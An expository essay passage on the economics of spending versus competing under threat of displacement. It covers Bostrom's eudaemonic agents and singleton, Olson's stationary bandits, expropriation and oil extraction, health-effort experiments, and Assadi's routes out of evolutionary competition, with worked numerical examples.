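Returns can't stay at 10 per cent for ever, and whether slower growth helps a spender keep its share depends on γ. With γ = 1, the agent in the race spends 2 per cent a year whatever the growth rate, so its share falls just as fast as before. An agent with γ = 2 cuts its spending from 6 per cent a year to 1 per cent as growth falls from 10 per cent to zero, so its share falls more slowly. An agent with γ = 0.5 spends more as growth slows. It reinvests everything while growth is above 4 per cent, and spends 4 per cent a year once growth has stopped.

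An agent loses no share by spending resources that it couldn't have turned into more of what it competes for. Suppose two landowners have equal farms and there is no more land to buy or clear. One saves as much of the harvest as possible, and the other holds a feast every autumn. Their farms will still be equal in a century. The same is true of two civilisations that live on the light of their own stars after every star within reach has an owner. The landowner who holds feasts falls behind only if supplying them exhausts the soil or the neighbour uses the saved grain to raise an army.

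If property isn't secure, the spender's safety depends on how much cheaper it is to defend wealth than to take it. If an attacker must spend ten times as much as a defender to win, the spender is safe until its rival is more than ten times richer, which takes 115 years. Each further tenfold advantage in defence adds another 115 years, so a hundredfold advantage keeps the spender safe for 230 years. If both face a common end with a 2 per cent annual hazard, the spender has a 10 per cent chance of surviving past 115 years and a 1 per cent chance of surviving past 230. If their ends are private, a line of spenders that keeps its habits will eventually become vulnerable, however large the fixed advantage in defence.

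## Does expecting to be displaced lead agents to spend or to compete harder?

Agents that expect to be displaced can spend their resources on present goals or compete harder to avoid displacement. Spending makes sense if displacement is unavoidable, but competing harder might prevent it. In the races described so far, the hazard of displacement stayed the same whatever the agents did, so they had no reason to compete harder to reduce it.

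Bostrom argues that if eudaemonic powers foresaw that rivals would outcompete them, they might cut back on the activities they value to compete, well before any rival overran them. Changes that selection would take a long time to produce could then happen immediately. The spending formulas seem to predict the opposite, because an agent with less time left spends a larger share of its resources. Which prediction applies depends on the threat, since agents should compete harder if effort improves their chances enough and spend if it doesn't.

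### How much effort must achieve

Suppose an agent has 100 units, which will triple if it invests them and survives. Its utility is linear (γ = 0), so it compares expected totals. If its chance of surviving is 25 per cent whether or not it invests, investing is worth 75 units and spending now is worth 100, so it should spend. If investing would make it stronger and raise that chance to 50 per cent, investing is worth 150 units, so it should invest.

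Investing breaks even with spending when the agent has a one in three chance of surviving, so a little influence over its survival isn't enough. If investing raised that chance from 25 to only 30 per cent, it would be worth 90 units, and the agent should still spend. But if the agent also values survival for its own sake, at more than another 200 units, the extra five percentage points are reason enough to invest.

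With curvature, the response is less abrupt. An agent with γ = 1 would immediately spend 80 of its 100 units if its chance were 25 per cent, and 67 if it were 50 per cent.

Bostrom's prediction holds only if the agent also expects to enjoy what it protects. If winning meant devoting half of the 300 units to permanent defence, investing would be worth only 75 units even with a 50 per cent chance of survival. Eudaemonic powers that must suppress their pleasures for ever to compete may therefore prefer to use their resources on pleasure now, unless they value survival itself.

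Agents that can wait a long time, like the Eudaimonians, face a similar choice every year. With 10 per cent growth, an 11 per cent hazard and no curvature, such an agent should spend everything immediately. But suppose guards costing 1 per cent of its holdings a year would cut the hazard to 8 per cent. Its holdings would then grow at 9 per cent, which is more than the 8 per cent hazard, so it should hire the guards and wait.

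Safety may also depend on how much an agent owns. Suppose an agent with γ = 1 and 10 per cent growth faces a hazard of 10 per cent a year when it owns 100 units, 5 per cent when it owns 200 and 20 per cent when it owns 50. If it considers only its current hazard, it will spend a share of its holdings equal to that hazard each year. With 125 units it will spend 8 per cent, so its holdings will grow and it will become safer. With 80 units it will spend 12.5 per cent and become both poorer and less safe. An agent that took into account that saving would make it safer would save more, but a very poor one might still be too far from safety to try to reach it.

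### Allies who doubt one another

An agent's chances often depend on what its allies do. Suppose a hundred allied towns each have 100 units and all face the same choice at the same time. Their chance of surviving an attack rises steadily with the number that invest, from 10 per cent if none do to 50 per cent if all do.

| Towns that invest | Chance of surviving | Value of investing 100 units | Value of spending them |
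|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30 | 100 |
| 25 | 20% | 60 | 100 |
| 50 | 30% | 90 | 100 |
| 75 | 40% | 120 | 100 |
| 100 | 50% | 150 | 100 |

A town gains from investing if at least 59 of the hundred towns invest. All of them should therefore invest if they expect 75 to do so, and none should if they expect 50. Both outcomes are stable because no town can do better by changing only its own choice, but every town is better off when they all invest.

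Expecting defeat can therefore bring it about. Towns that expect 50 investors think they have a 30 per cent chance of winning, but by acting on that belief they reduce the chance to 10 per cent. They will probably lose, and their forecast will then seem to have been right. A rumour that some of the allies have started feasting could be enough to cause this, even if the enemy grows no stronger.

Public pledges could help these towns, since each wants to keep its pledge if it believes the others will keep theirs. Pledges are less reliable if the money goes into a shared wall that benefits its builders no more than anyone else. Suppose each unit a town pays towards the wall is worth 0.2 units to every town, or 20 in total. The town that pays still loses 0.8 units, so it would rather not pay, even if it fully expects the others to.

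In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) argues that small groups often overcome this problem and large ones don't. A band of 50 to 100 hunter-gatherers contains only a few families, so each gains noticeably from keeping the peace and can withhold its help from families that don't co-operate. In a society of a million, each person's share of the benefit is about a millionth. Olson thinks large societies got peace mainly because someone strong enough to rob them found ruling them more profitable.

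### Rulers and owners who may lose everything

Olson's example is Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his subjects heavily but suppressed roving bandits. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, while a ruler who will tax the same people next year gains by leaving them enough to go on producing. But Olson argues that a ruler who cares only about the coming year has the same incentives as a roving bandit. He gains by seizing any property worth more than that year's tax on it, refusing to repay debts and printing money.

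Suppose a herd of cattle yields 8 units of tax a year, and the ruler could seize it and sell it for 60 units. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects ten more years in power would collect 80 units by taxing the herd and should leave it alone. One who expects five more years would collect 40 and should seize it. Now suppose the owners fear seizure and stop breeding cattle, so the tax falls to 5 units a year. The ruler who expects ten more years would then collect only 50 units in tax and should seize the herd too, so the owners' fear has created the danger, as it did among the allied towns.

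An absolute ruler can't easily reassure his subjects with a promise, because no court can make him keep it. Olson suggests that this is why subjects could sincerely wish a king a long life. He adds that hereditary succession may have benefited them, since a king who cares about his heirs has reason to look further ahead.

Olson points to many confiscations, unpaid debts and debased coinages, but these cases don't show how much more often insecure rulers plunder than secure ones. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) also questions whether settled rulers behave like profit-maximisers, giving Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Olson blames most of the harm autocrats do on their desire for armies, prestige and territory. A ruler who expects a long reign has a reason to keep the country productive, but may still use what it produces for conquest.

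Insecurity can also make a ruler invest more. If new ports and factories win supporters, a threatened ruler can improve the odds of survival by building them, like the agent that can raise its chance to 50 per cent. But a ruler may prefer not to build a road for sending troops to the provinces, for fear that rebels will use it to reach the capital.

Owners of natural resources face a similar threat from governments. In 1975 the economist Ngo Van Long showed that a company that fears nationalisation extracts its resources faster. In a simple case, a company owns an oilfield that costs nothing to pump, and each year there is a chance h that the government takes it without compensation. The company can sell a barrel today and earn interest at a rate r, or leave it in the ground and risk losing it. Waiting pays only if the price rises by at least r + h a year.

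If each 1 per cent rise in price reduces sales by 2 per cent, the company extracts a share 2(r + h) of the remaining oil each year. At 4 per cent interest, that is 8 per cent a year with no threat and 20 per cent with a hazard of 6 per cent. After ten years, 45 per cent of the oil is left in the safe field and 14 per cent in the threatened one. The earlier spending formula gives the same rate for a resource that doesn't grow, if γ is a half and the interest rate replaces pure time preference.

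The company in this calculation can't change its hazard, but the threat lowers the value of the field to the company by 37 per cent, so it would gain by giving the government any smaller share of its revenue in return for complete security. Such a deal depends on the government keeping its word. Without a deal, the threat also discourages companies from exploring and drilling, so it may slow extraction where there are no wells yet.

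### Risks that people can and cannot control

The psychologists Gillian Pepper and Daniel Nettle have tested a similar idea about health. If a volcano has a 40 per cent chance of killing someone before heart disease would, a better diet has at most a 60 per cent chance of doing them any good. People who face more dangers beyond their control should therefore put less effort into avoiding those they can control.

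Pepper and Nettle (2014), in *Out of control mortality matters*, told 72 people in Britain one of two invented stories about others of their age and sex in their area. In one, these people died 13 years early, perhaps because of traffic accidents and air pollution. In the other, they lived 13 years longer than average, perhaps because of their diet and exercise. Participants then chose a prize to win in a draw, either fruit or chocolates of equal value. Thirty-one per cent of those who heard about early, uncontrollable deaths chose fruit, compared with 57 per cent of those who heard about long lives within people's control.

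The stories differed in both length of life and control, so a second experiment with 195 people varied them separately. When the causes were controllable, 75 per cent chose fruit after hearing that local people died young and 71 per cent after hearing that they were living longer. When the causes were uncontrollable, 51 per cent chose fruit in both cases. People's choices thus seemed to depend more on whether they thought their efforts mattered than on how long they expected to live.

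The third experiment took place in a shopping centre, where 237 people thought they were answering an opinion poll. A question on their card suggested that local people were living longer, either because the streets were safer or because people looked after themselves better. Of those who read about safer streets, 22 per cent chose fruit, compared with 34 per cent of those who read about people looking after themselves. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Some participants let their children choose, and others wanted chocolates to give at Christmas, which may have weakened the effect.

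These results fit the theory, but they have a simpler possible explanation. The stories about controllable causes may just have reminded people to eat well, because only those stories mentioned diet or looking after oneself. In the second experiment, 55 per cent of people who heard no story chose fruit, almost the same as among those who heard about uncontrollable causes, so hearing about uncontrollable dangers did little to put people off fruit. In the two online experiments, the stories had no effect on how much people said they intended to exercise, drink or look after their health.

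Brown and Pepper (2024), in *The Relationship Between Perceived Uncontrollable Mortality Risk and Health Effort*, repeated an earlier survey by Pepper and Nettle, though not these experiments. The survey asked people how likely they were to reach average life expectancy if they did everything they could to stay healthy and safe. Among 1,463 British adults, those who thought more of their risk of dying was beyond their control reported making less effort to look after their health, as in the original American sample of 438. Pooling the available studies gave a medium-sized link between this belief and health effort. Poor health could also contribute to this link by making people feel less in control and leaving them with less energy to exercise. The belief accounted for only 24 per cent of the link between people's financial position and their health effort, compared with about 90 per cent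 in the original survey.

This experimental method has a mixed record. *The influence of mortality and socioeconomic status on risk and delayed rewards* (Pepper and colleagues, 2017) reports three failed attempts to reproduce an American finding that reminders of death affect people's patience and risk-taking differently depending on how well off they were as children. The survey is therefore better evidence than the fruit-choice experiment, but it can't show that a sense of control causes people to invest in their health.

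### Property rights and alliances

If people invest more when they expect to keep the results, secure property should reduce present spending. An oil company that no longer fears nationalisation can leave more oil in the ground. Olson argues that owners need protection from their government as well as from thieves, so the government must be strong enough to last but unable to seize property at will. He finds such governments only in secure democracies. Their leaders may hold office for even less time than autocrats do, but the courts outlast those leaders, and people confidently set up trusts for their great-grandchildren.

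Secure property lets savers expect a longer future, but it doesn't weaken selection for growth. It protects fitness maximisers' savings too, and faster rivals would still reach any unclaimed territory first, as with Hanson's colonists.

Alliances can lengthen the future their members expect by giving each member reason to believe that the others will invest. Bostrom thinks that each side in a war over resources would probably include both eudaemonic agents and others. The sides would bargain for the support of undecided agents, so some eudaemonic agents could be among the winners. If advanced minds could commit permanently to an alliance, perhaps by letting others inspect their motives, the winners could remain safe for ever. An agent that expects such bargaining has reason to save resources, because it would have little to offer allies if it had spent everything.

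Reliable commitments may be hard to make. Assadi considers two countries that agree one of them would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources 60 to 40 and avoid fighting, but the stronger country might then use its gains to demand more. To guard against this, each country could deposit money that it would lose by breaking the treaty, or they could jointly build machines to enforce it.

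Such machines might contain hidden tricks. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write software for nuclear inspections that looked honest but would accept fake warheads as real. With the winning program, a country could pass off an object containing very little nuclear material as a warhead and take credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

An alliance can weaken selection among its members by protecting those that spend on present goals. But it still has to compete with outsiders, and an alliance that supports a lot of present spending will fall behind one that doesn't.

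### A power with no rivals

For this reason, Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers or even a shared moral code that provided for its own enforcement. A singleton could tax activities that serve only growth, subsidise eudaemonic ones and ban the most dangerous kinds of agent. Bostrom prefers taxes to a general ban because they would let the most productive non-eudaemonic work continue.

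Suppose two agents have equal holdings that grow at 5 per cent a year, and one spends 1 per cent of its holdings each year. A yearly tax of 0.5 per cent on the saver's holdings, paid to the spender, would make both grow at 4.5 per cent and keep their shares equal. A country that imposed this tax alone would slowly fall behind a rival that taxed nobody and reinvested everything. A singleton has no such rival, so it can weaken selection against spenders for as long as it lasts. If spenders trust the singleton, they will also expect a longer future.

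But a singleton could itself become the main danger. Bostrom accepts that creating one might increase the risk of a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind, because it would have no competitors. If eudaemonic agents saw a 2 per cent chance each year that the singleton would take everything they owned, they would have as much reason to spend as if a rival posed the same threat.

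### Three ways out of competition

Assadi thinks three conditions could prevent competition from determining the future: world government, strong co-ordination among independent powers, and a strong advantage for defence over attack. He finds it difficult to see how humanity could choose its future without at least one of them. If he is right, an evolutionary future is at least as likely as the case in which none of the three holds.

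Assadi proposes a calculation but gives no figures. Suppose world government has an even chance, co-ordination has an even chance if there is no world government, and defence has an even chance if there is neither. The chance that all three fail is then 12.5 per cent, assuming that humanity survives. Getting it below 1 per cent would require a probability of about 78 per cent at each step. Even these estimates could be too optimistic, because a world government might collapse or allow competition to continue.

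Assadi's example of co-ordination is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s its members limited the number of licences and divided the waters into numbered places. They drew lots for these places and moved along by one each day, with no outside authority to enforce the rules. A fisher who expects others to empty the sea has reason to catch as much as possible now. The limit on licences made it more likely that fish would remain in later years, and the rotation ended the race for the best places. The scheme therefore lengthened the fishers' expected futures and weakened competition between them. But they were neighbours who could easily watch one another, which would be much harder for powers on different continents or around different stars.

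A strong defensive advantage can do both without any agreement. Before ships could reach them, hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans could keep their way of life however productive farmers elsewhere became. Better ships ended that protection, so agents that rely on distance still have to worry about new technology. Assadi mentions a more permanent barrier, the expansion of the universe, which in tens of billions of years will separate groups of galaxies so completely that none can affect another. Agents that hope for this protection would first have to survive the competition until then with their values intact.
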